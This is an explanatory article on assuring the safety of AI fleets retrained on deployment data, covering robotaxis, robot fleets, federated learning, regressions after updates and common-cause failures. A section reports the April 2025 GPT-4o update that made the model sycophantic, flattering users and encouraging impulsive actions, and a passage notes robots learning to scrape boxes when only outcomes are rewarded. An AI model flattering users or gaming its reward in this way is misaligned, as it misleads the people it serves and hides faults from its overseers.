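# Safety assurance for AI systems that learn from pooled deployment data across many units

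## How a fleet learns from its own operation

Cars, robots, medical devices and software assistants increasingly send records of their use back to the company that made them. The company trains a new model on those records and installs it on the deployed copies of the product. A *unit* is one deployed copy. A *fleet* is all the units that run versions of the same model and feed the same training process. *Deployment data* is what the units record in real use, including sensor logs and human corrections.

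Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that a system is acceptably safe. For most machines, an authority examines the design once, and the manufacturer then builds copies that match it. This arrangement suits a learning fleet poorly because the design keeps changing after the examination.

### One event from the street to the release

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction where a road crew moved the lanes overnight. The old paint is still visible, but cones mark the new path. The car drives between two cones into the closed lane and continues without hitting anything, and its sensors record the whole event.

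A car produces far more data than its operator would want to upload, so a rule, called a *trigger*, has to select which events to send. Waymo, which runs robotaxis with no human driver in several US cities, leaves much of this selection to a program it calls the Critic. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the Critic automatically flags poor driving, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) adds feedback from riders and communities as a second source. This feedback matters because it does not depend on Waymo's models. Hard braking is obvious in a car's log, but the log shows very little if the car rolls through a closed lane at normal speed because it never recognised the cones. The Critic then has to detect what the driving model missed, and Waymo builds both from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model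 could in principle affect both.

The recording then needs a label, because it shows only what the car did, and training needs some indication of what it should have done. Waymo's automatic tools sort the recording into categories, and the company also generates a better alternative to the flagged behaviour (here, a path that follows the cones) to use as a training example. Engineers then retrain the models. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, then distils them into smaller "students", which learn to reproduce the teacher's behaviour on the car's computer. The student needs testing because it is the model used on the road.

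Testing starts in simulation, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo writes that the new version goes out only after its safety framework has found no unreasonable risk. That version, together with its software and its own identity, is called a *release*. Waymo (2023) described updates as already arriving "like clockwork" across the entire fleet. The update therefore changes every car, including cars in cities with no such junction. It also changes how they drive on ordinary streets, because retraining adjusts parameters that the model uses everywhere.

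Waymo's cars had a similar problem in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began sending out new software on 16 June, and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, eleven weeks after the first event. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

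Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank. Elsewhere in the filing, it wrote that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Either a badly trained network or a hand-written rule could cause this. The filing doesn't show whether training produced the fault or whether retraining removed it, so the episode is not evidence that fleet learning failed. It does provide real figures for how widely and quickly a release spreads.

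### Pooled retraining

In *pooled retraining*, the loop described above, units upload recordings, the company trains a model on them centrally, and that model stays frozen until the next release. The company can replay the recordings, but outsiders see only what it chooses or is required to show them.

Tesla works this way too. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software assists a human driver, who must watch the road throughout. In the release notes for version 14.3, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla attributes better handling of complex traffic lights to training on hard examples from its fleet, and better handling of objects that lean into the car's path to infrequent events from the fleet. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, camera clips for fleet learning leave the car only if the owner has agreed, last at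 most 30 seconds, and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that Tesla collects such clips only in limited scenarios and that its data may not capture an entire event. These limits are good for privacy, but they also mean that an engineer who finds a misleading clip in the training set cannot easily find out which car sent it or what happened in the minute before.

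Robot makers have made the same loop much faster. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put one shared model on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots' own attempts, plus occasional human interventions, fed a central learner that periodically sent back an updated model. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after only a few hours of real-world interaction. They criticise the older cycle of collecting, training and then deploying because it cannot use new experience immediately. They are right, but the delay is also when testing happens.

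*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that learns from fleets of up to 96 robots. Human operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but they give no further demonstrations after the initial training. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches a shared store of all the robots' successful attempts for the most similar stretches. It then trains more often on the actions in those stretches.

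During such a run, different robots may use different versions of the model. The system attaches the version to every action it sends a robot, so an investigator could in principle trace which version produced each action. There is no fixed version to test until someone stops the process and picks one, and the intermediate versions control real robot arms before then.

### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, the units do part of the training themselves and send back model updates, while the raw data stays on each unit. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging.

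1. The server picks a random fraction of the units and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each chosen unit k trains that model on its own nₖ examples. It works through them in small batches, possibly several times over, and after each batch moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Each unit sends its changed model back.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its unit's share of the examples, and starts the next round from the result.

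With n for the total number of examples on the units taking part, step 4 is:

new model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (model of unit k)

Suppose three robotaxis take part in the round, and one parameter starts at 1.0. Only car A has driven through the new junction.

| Unit | Examples nₖ | Share nₖ/n | Value it returns | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
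| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Fleet | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 1.16 |

Training on car A's data changed the parameter by 1.0 in A's own copy of the model. The fleet's model changes by 0.16, of which A contributes 0.10. The rule weights updates by the number of examples, regardless of their importance, so a rare and important lesson from A has only a tenth of its original effect. Later rounds can increase that effect if A, or another car that has met the junction, keeps taking part. The server repeats this calculation for each of the millions of parameters in a real model.

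McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging the weights of neural networks can, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model. They trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but did better than either of them on the full training set when they had started from the same values. Federated averaging relies on this second result, so it begins every round by sending every participant the same model.

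The method limits inspection by design. The server doesn't need to identify who sent an update or keep the update after applying it. If the fleet learns an unwanted behavior, investigators may therefore have no recording to replay and no way to trace the updates that caused it. The same anonymity helps an attacker who sends corrupted updates. Testers can still evaluate a fixed version, because the server holds a single model after each round and can freeze any of them.

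Google has trained models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. A keyboard's mistakes do little harm, but the system runs on millions of phones, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) compares it in detail with its replacement. In the old system, phones computed their updates locally, and Google used cryptography to limit what its server could extract from any single upload. In the new one, phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, to sealed server hardware that runs only programs named in advance. Google must publish those programs in a public log, where outsiders can read them, before any phone will upload. Google's own operators cannot read the data.

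The inspector's position has therefore reversed, and the training procedure is now open to inspection while no one can see the examples. An auditor can verify a promise about privacy, but that doesn't show whether the model learned the right thing. Google also redefined "federated" in 2024 around users' control over their data. Under McMahan's original definition, training data never reaches the server, so by that standard the new Gboard system is pooled retraining on data that no one can see.

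The change affected which phones' data shaped the model. For a Japanese language model, the old system drew on 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, and it favoured phones that were free often or at hours when few others were. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Google then tested fixed versions of an English model in a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each arm. That model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor.

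### On-unit adaptation

The third pattern is *on-unit adaptation*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration calls "learning" AI, as opposed to "learned" AI. The robotaxi would change its own model after the bad junction, with no new release, and nothing would have to leave the car. Nobody would see what the car had learned unless the maker read the model out again, and a factory test would cover only the model the car started with. After a month, a thousand cars would be running a thousand different models. The fleet would also lose its main attraction, because the other 999 cars would learn nothing from the junction. Waymo, Tesla, Google and both robot teams instead describe sending the new model back to the unit from a server.

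### The case for the loop, and the trouble with it

When a human driver learns from experience that a junction is dangerous, other drivers are no safer, but a fleet needs to learn it only once. Wang and colleagues point out that any single robot meets only a small portion of the situations that the whole fleet will meet. The best evidence that lessons carry over to other units comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which tested each model on two robots that had supplied no training data. On a phone-packaging task, learning with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, reducing failures from 25 to 2 in 120 attempts. Larger fleets generally did better when collection time per robot was held constant. Packing phones is very different from driving, and two failures in 120 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of 5%, but the improvement is large.

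Refusing updates also carries risk. Once an operator knows that its cars misread a certain kind of lane closure, every car running the old version has a known hazard. The operator can instead keep the cars away from the hazard, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. This is called narrowing the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that EU rules for automated vehicles make the criteria for acceptable risk specific to the ODD. A claim of safety therefore has little meaning until someone has stated the ODD.

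The safety claim usually takes the form of an *assurance case* (called a safety case in some industries), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Waymo's assurance case, which ties claims to arguments and evidence and adds continuous monitoring to find gaps once the cars are in service.

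The basic difficulty is that tests, approvals and assurance cases apply to one version of the software, and the loop is designed to replace versions. The better the loop works, the sooner no unit runs the version that the evidence covers.

Tesla has applied for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its *Article 39* dashboard reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025, and lower collision rates than in Teslas under manual control. It states that the fleet-wide comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. The results are broken down by road class, by who or what was driving, and by quarter, but not by software version, so the total covers a year of driving rather than a particular release. A European car running a 2026 version would have software that drove none of those miles. Whether they are evidence that the 2026 version is safe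 depends on how much it has in common with the versions that drove them.

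## How retraining on fleet data creates new errors

A retrained model can drive better on average than its predecessor and still fail at a junction that its predecessor handled well. This can happen without an attack on the system. Some of these errors come from the data, because a fleet records some failures far more often than others. Others come from training, which lowers the average error without specifically protecting cases the model already handles correctly.

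### Failures that nobody noticed

Upload triggers catch hard braking or a driver grabbing the wheel, but they miss most failures that cause neither. Suppose a fleet drives through 100,000 lane closures in a month and gets 1,000 of them wrong. In half of those, the car brakes hard or swerves. In the other half, it rolls into the closed lane at normal speed and nobody reacts. With invented upload rates, the month looks like this:

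| | Happened | Chance of upload | Uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt errors | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Quiet errors | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Correct passes | 99,000 | 1% | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,450 |

Quiet errors make up half of the real errors but only 10 of the 460 uploaded ones, so the errors used for retraining are almost all abrupt. The uploads also give a poor estimate of how often the cars fail. Dividing the 460 errors by all 100,000 passes gives 0.46%, less than half the true rate of 1%, while dividing them by the 1,450 uploads gives 32%.

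Retraining can make the estimate worse. Suppose the next version makes 400 fewer abrupt errors, but half of that reduction comes from braking less readily near cones, which turns 200 abrupt errors into quiet ones. The cars now make 100 abrupt errors and 700 quiet ones, 800 in all. At the same upload rates, the company receives uploads of 90 abrupt errors and 14 quiet ones. Its count has fallen by 77%, although the cars make only 20% fewer errors.

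Statisticians correct for uneven sampling by dividing each count by its chance of upload: 450/0.9 + 10/0.02 = 1,000. But the company can't get the 2% figure from triggered uploads, because they don't show how many quiet errors the trigger missed. It has to upload some passes at random and pay people to check them. A random 1% would contain 1,000 passes and about 10 errors, though chance could easily make that 5 or 15. Random uploads work for measuring common errors but are nearly useless for finding one that happens once in a million passes, so the company needs triggers as well.

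The robot experiments avoid part of this problem by keeping whole attempts. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots upload complete episodes, including those in which no operator stepped in, and in *Learning from Fleet Experience* an operator labels every attempt. This is practical for a few dozen supervised robots but much less so for thousands of cars. The label also covers only the outcome. If a robot scrapes a box along the shelf but still puts it in the right place, the attempt counts as a success unless the criteria forbid scraping, and the robots may then learn to scrape boxes.

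### How a model shapes its own training data

A model's actions determine which situations the fleet encounters, and so what it can record. When Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone events of 2026, its cars had fewer chances to record freeway construction zones.

The classic analysis of this effect comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a model copies a human driver and errs on a fraction ε of its steps, as measured in situations that the human got into. A drive has T steps. If the car recovers from each error at once, it makes about εT errors. But a good driver never drifts halfway onto the shoulder, so the recordings contain no example of getting back. In the worst case, the first error leads to errors at every later step. The expected number is then roughly

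ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is about 5 errors per drive instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of errors. The error rate measured on the human's recordings would still be 0.1%.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first model on the expert's recordings.
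2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The training data now include examples of driving on the shoulder and returning from it. If the expert can recover from a single mistake with few further errors, and the model can fit the combined data well, the number of errors grows in proportion to T instead of T².

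Step 3 takes a lot of work, because the expert has to label every situation, including the many in which nothing seems wrong. A later variant, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), has a person watch the robot and take over when that seems necessary. This takes much less work, but it brings back the selection problem, because the model gets corrections only for mistakes that the person noticed.

Recent fleet work tries to reduce its dependence on such corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses HG-DAgger only to prepare the first model. Later training uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. Wang and colleagues train a second network, a critic, to estimate from recorded outcomes how promising an action is, then shift the robots' model towards actions the critic rates highly. On four long tasks such as brewing tea, their method scored 0.91 out of 1, against 0.73 for their version of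 HG-DAgger with the same four hours on the fleet. The result supports using failures as well as corrections, but the method still depends on human judgement, because the critic's only reward is a person's verdict that the attempt succeeded.

Learned simulators are another way for errors to feed back into training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the consequences of actions. If such a model loses track of a hidden obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and a planner may choose that path. Searching for the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. A driving model trained on these predictions can keep the bias even when the simulator no longer runs in the car. Testing in the same simulator may also miss the bias, so according to the survey, the value of such a test depends on how independent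 the simulator is from the system under test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots have their own feedback loop because users rate their answers. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that post to 29 April. OpenAI gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

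OpenAI scores a model's trial answers with several reward signals and trains the model to produce answers that score higher. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Neither post reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

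The update did well in most of its tests, including OpenAI's standard evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a preference for flattery would raise the model's score both in training and in the test meant to catch training errors. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no test for it in the release process.

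The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

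### Better on average, worse on some cases

Biased data are not necessary for an update to break something. A *newly broken case* is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Research papers call it a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the share of such cases among all test cases:

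negative flip rate = (cases where old was right and new is wrong) / (all cases)

Suppose an operator tests two versions on the same 100,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93,500 | 1,500 | 95,000 |
| Old version wrong | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The update fixes 2,500 cases and breaks 1,500, so the negative flip rate is 1.5%. More than a third of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make. The accuracy figures don't show this, because they depend only on the difference between fixed and broken cases. The same rise from 95% to 96% is consistent with any number of newly broken cases from 0 to 4,000. If the new version's 4,000 errors were distributed at random, 95% of them, or 3,800, would be on cases the old version got right.

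Retraining can break cases the old model got right because many different settings of a network's parameters give nearly the same average error but fail on different inputs. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier whose training differed only in the random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test photographs, but on 10.4% one was right and the other wrong, so replacing one with the other would break 5.2% of cases without improving overall accuracy. In another experiment, they doubled the training data, which is closer to what a fleet does. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of all test images went from right to wrong. Some images also went from right to wrong when the new training started from the old model's parameters instead of random values.

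Retraining can also make a model forget old skills, because it changes parameters those skills depend on, and nothing corrects the damage if the old examples are missing. A fleet that retrains mostly on summer recordings could get worse in snow. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to replay some old data during training, penalise changes to important parameters, or update only some of the parameters. None of these guarantees that old skills survive, so the new model still needs testing, though certified bounds on the update may replace some of it.

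Wang and colleagues' robots already combine several of these measures. Their training mixes old recordings with new ones, keeps the model close to a fixed reference version, and during deployment updates only the part of the model that generates actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead keeps a rolling window of successful attempts, so old successes eventually drop out of training. Its mathematical analysis shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a small enough update raises the average success rate, though the success rate from some starting positions could still fall.

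Adding new categories also causes new errors. When Yan and colleagues expanded a classifier from 500 categories to 1,000, it began to misclassify 8.1% of test images from the original 500. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that each added category leaves less room between neighbouring ones, so a small shift in a boundary can change a previously confident answer. Similarly, a car that learns to recognise electric scooters might start to misidentify some bicycles.

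Recent measurements come mostly from language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested five updates of small open models. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the updates made 25% to 29% of previously correct answers wrong, although four of the five raised accuracy. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) had successive models grade search results with the same prompt and compared their grades with human ones. The two papers use different denominators, so the table gives both.

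| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Newly broken, share of all cases | Newly broken, share of cases the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, twice the data | Photographs | +4.9 points | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Exam questions | +2.1 points | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | about 2.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading search results | about −21 points | 28.0% | about 48% |
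| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Grading search results | almost none | 2.3% | about 5% |

The 28% must be a share of all cases, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements. Accuracy fell by about 21 points from 58%, and losing 28% of those correct judgements would have lowered it by only about 16 points.

The highest rates probably overstate what to expect from a driving fleet. On the exam questions, the old Qwen model was right only 42% of the time and had to answer without reasoning first, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which any update can turn into wrong answers. On school mathematics, where it was right about 90% of the time, far fewer correct answers became wrong. The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was also a change of generation, whereas the two Gemini versions belong to a series of four that Google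 released within three and a half months, which is closer to a fleet's regular updates. Even between those two versions, about one in twenty previously correct grades became wrong, and accuracy changed too little to reveal it.

### When people have learned the old version's faults

A new error does more harm if people have learned to trust the system in that kind of case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game played by paid online workers. An AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's judgement would also earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning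 when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, the teams did better. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had not changed, because the workers made mistakes while relearning when to trust it. The game was artificial and deliberately penalized misplaced trust heavily, but misplaced trust is also dangerous for a driver who supervises a car and has learned which junctions need attention. A driver who is told only that the new version is safer on average still doesn't know which junctions need attention after the update.

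Bansal and colleagues then retrained simple models on real records, increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000. One model, which predicted deaths in hospital, became clearly better overall but was still right on only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right.

### Testing for broken cases and training against them

The standard defence is a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that the operator runs on both the current version and the candidate. It usually contains past failures and situations that the system already handles well. Comparing the results identifies each case that only the candidate fails, so engineers can check what kind of error it is. The negative flip rate doesn't show this, because it counts a clumsy lane change and a missed pedestrian equally.

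A rule that no case may break would stop almost every release, since even retraining the same network on the same data broke 5.2% of cases in Yan and colleagues' test. Operators therefore have to tolerate some breaks and reserve strict limits for the dangerous ones. A suite also contains only the cases somebody thought to include. If it is built from triggered uploads, it lacks errors that don't trigger one, like those in the lane-closure example. OpenAI's evaluations had no sycophancy test until after it had released a sycophantic model to the public. And once developers train on the suite's own cases, passing them is only weak evidence that the system handles similar cases elsewhere.

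Tests are especially likely to miss errors that violate requirements nobody wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met individual requirements after updates. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases, and drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Users may rely on such behavior without knowing it, and test authors have no written requirement to test against.

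Training can also discourage breaks directly. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs:

total loss = ordinary error + Σ (α + β × [old model was right]) × (distance between old and new outputs)

The bracket equals 1 if the old model got that training example right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new model is penalized for departing from the old one on every example, and the penalty is weighted six times as heavily where the old model was right. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same network on the same data, these settings cut newly broken cases from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Raising β to 20 increased the error rate by three percentage points and made newly broken cases more common than they were without the penalty.

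The loss of accuracy was larger when the new model had more data to learn from. Focal distillation cut newly broken images from 4.0% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 23.7% to 24.8%. Per 100,000 images, it avoided about 1,100 breaks and gave up about 2,400 fixes. That trade-off could be worthwhile if drivers rely on the old behaviour, but harmful if the lost fixes concern pedestrians. *Margin Preserving Training* notes that a model may similarly learn new categories poorly if training protects the old ones too strongly. Bansal and colleagues found that a mild penalty on new errors reduces accuracy only slightly, while a strong one reduces it more.

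Combining many models breaks fewer cases without this loss of accuracy. When Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and new versions, only 1.7% of cases broke. But this needs about 16 times the computation, and they consider it impractical for large systems. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions a 2024 approach that needs less computation, which mixes the old and new models' parameters. It also warns that replacing a supporting component, such as the search tool that finds documents for a language model, can break individual queries even if nobody retrains the model.

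An operator can also keep the old model in service alongside the new one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the old and new predictions, or combine them, for each input. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. When they judged risk by comparing the two models, this caught between 27% and 31% of the newly broken answers in their three test cases. It also discarded some answers that the new model improved, and overall accuracy clearly rose in only one case, by 1.8 points. They picked the warning signals after seeing the results, which an operator can't do before a release. A car would also need enough computing power to run both models.

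## How a fault spreads through a fleet and how staged release limits it

A regression suite will miss some of the cases that an update breaks, and the release then installs the same faults in every unit. This changes how failures cluster in time, even if the average number of failures stays the same.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has a 0.001 chance of stopping in traffic on a given day. If the cars stop for unrelated reasons, such as a flat tyre or a dirty sensor, about 4 stop per day, and a day with 40 stops would practically never happen. Now suppose that every stop has the same cause, a condition that arises on one day in 1,000 and stops every car. Each car's chance is still 0.001 and the average is still 4 stops per day, but all 4,000 cars now stop on the same day.

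A *common-cause failure* is the failure of many units from one shared fault or condition. It does more harm than the same number of separate failures because many units can fail at once, leaving too few tow trucks to clear them and too little room for traffic to get past. An operator with enough tow trucks for 10 stops a day can keep up with unrelated stops spread out over time, and an ambulance can usually drive around one stopped car.

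Common-cause failures also make a track record misleading. The chance that the shared condition does not occur for a whole year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. In such a year, the fleet with the shared cause has no stops, while the fleet with unrelated stops has about 1,460. Anyone comparing the annual totals would therefore prefer the fleet with the shared cause, even though it can block a whole city.

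Real fleets lie between these extremes. For n cars that each stop with probability p, and a correlation ρ between the stops of any two cars, the variance of the daily total is:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With no correlation between cars, the daily total typically varies by about 2 around its average of 4. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 41 and raises the typical variation to about 13. In a fleet of 10 cars, the same correlation would add only 9% to the variance. A correlation that hardly matters in a small trial can therefore be the main source of risk in a large fleet.

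### The beta factor and its limits

Reliability engineers met this problem long ago in backup equipment, such as the spare pumps of a nuclear plant. The *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, describes it with one number:

β = (rate of common-cause failures) / (rate of all failures)

Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability p when needed, and a fraction β of those failures have a shared cause that disables both pumps. The chance that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if the pumps failed independently. Adding the second pump therefore makes a total loss of pumping about 10 times less likely, rather than 1,000 times.

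With a β of 0.1, an average of 3.6 robotaxis stop independently each day, and all 4,000 stop together about once every 27 years.

The model suits a learning fleet poorly. It allows only single failures and total ones, while most shared conditions reach part of a fleet, such as the cars in one city. Engineers estimate β from the failure history of similar equipment, but each release can remove old shared faults and add new ones. Shared faults can also look like unrelated failures in that history. If a thousand cars misread the same kind of road sign on a thousand different days, the log contains only scattered single failures, and β looks small. But the fault is in every car, and an event that puts such signs all over a city would trigger it in all the cars there at once. The model also leaves out failures that cause other failures, which matter when stopped cars compete for the same help.

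### Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3 to a limited group of early-access drivers. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) lists 11,704 cars with the release. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update on cars still waiting for it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Its engineers reproduced the fault by evening, tested a correction overnight, and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

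This failure involved learned components, but Tesla did not trace it to learning. The release broke communication between two chips when a car woke from a mode in which one of them sleeps. Neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently, and the system could register negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the brakes. Retraining the networks would not have repaired the connection. A test drive that began with both chips fully awake would have missed the fault.

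### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file of new detection rules that crashed the computers that loaded it. The company withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than eight million machines that received the file in those 78 minutes crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

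The rules belonged to a type with 21 inputs, but the program that read them received only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for months because the program never looked for the missing value. All twelve automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, and the rules CrowdStrike released in March and April didn't use that input either. The July file was the first to require a specific value there, so the earlier successful releases were no evidence that it was safe. A validation tool approved the file on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be present, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing one.

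CrowdStrike describes the rules as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI models in its product, so no learning was involved. The incident matters for learning fleets because of how the file was distributed. CrowdStrike released its main program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the rule files, because the company treated them as configuration data. A robotaxi operator could make the same mistake with a new map or a changed threshold if its staged process covers only new models.

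### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

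In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

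Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. SFCTA also lists at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

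A queue of this kind can form suddenly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in total. Suppose 20 are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, for a total of 40. If 800 cars each drive for 30 minutes between requests, they send about 27 a minute, and hardly any car waits. If they drive only 15 minutes between requests, the queue grows until 200 cars are standing still, each waiting five minutes for an answer. Apart from Waymo's total, these figures are invented, but the jump from almost no queue to a quarter of the fleet is typical of a service near its limit. Actual gridlock can be worse. According to a Stanford CIS analysis, some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

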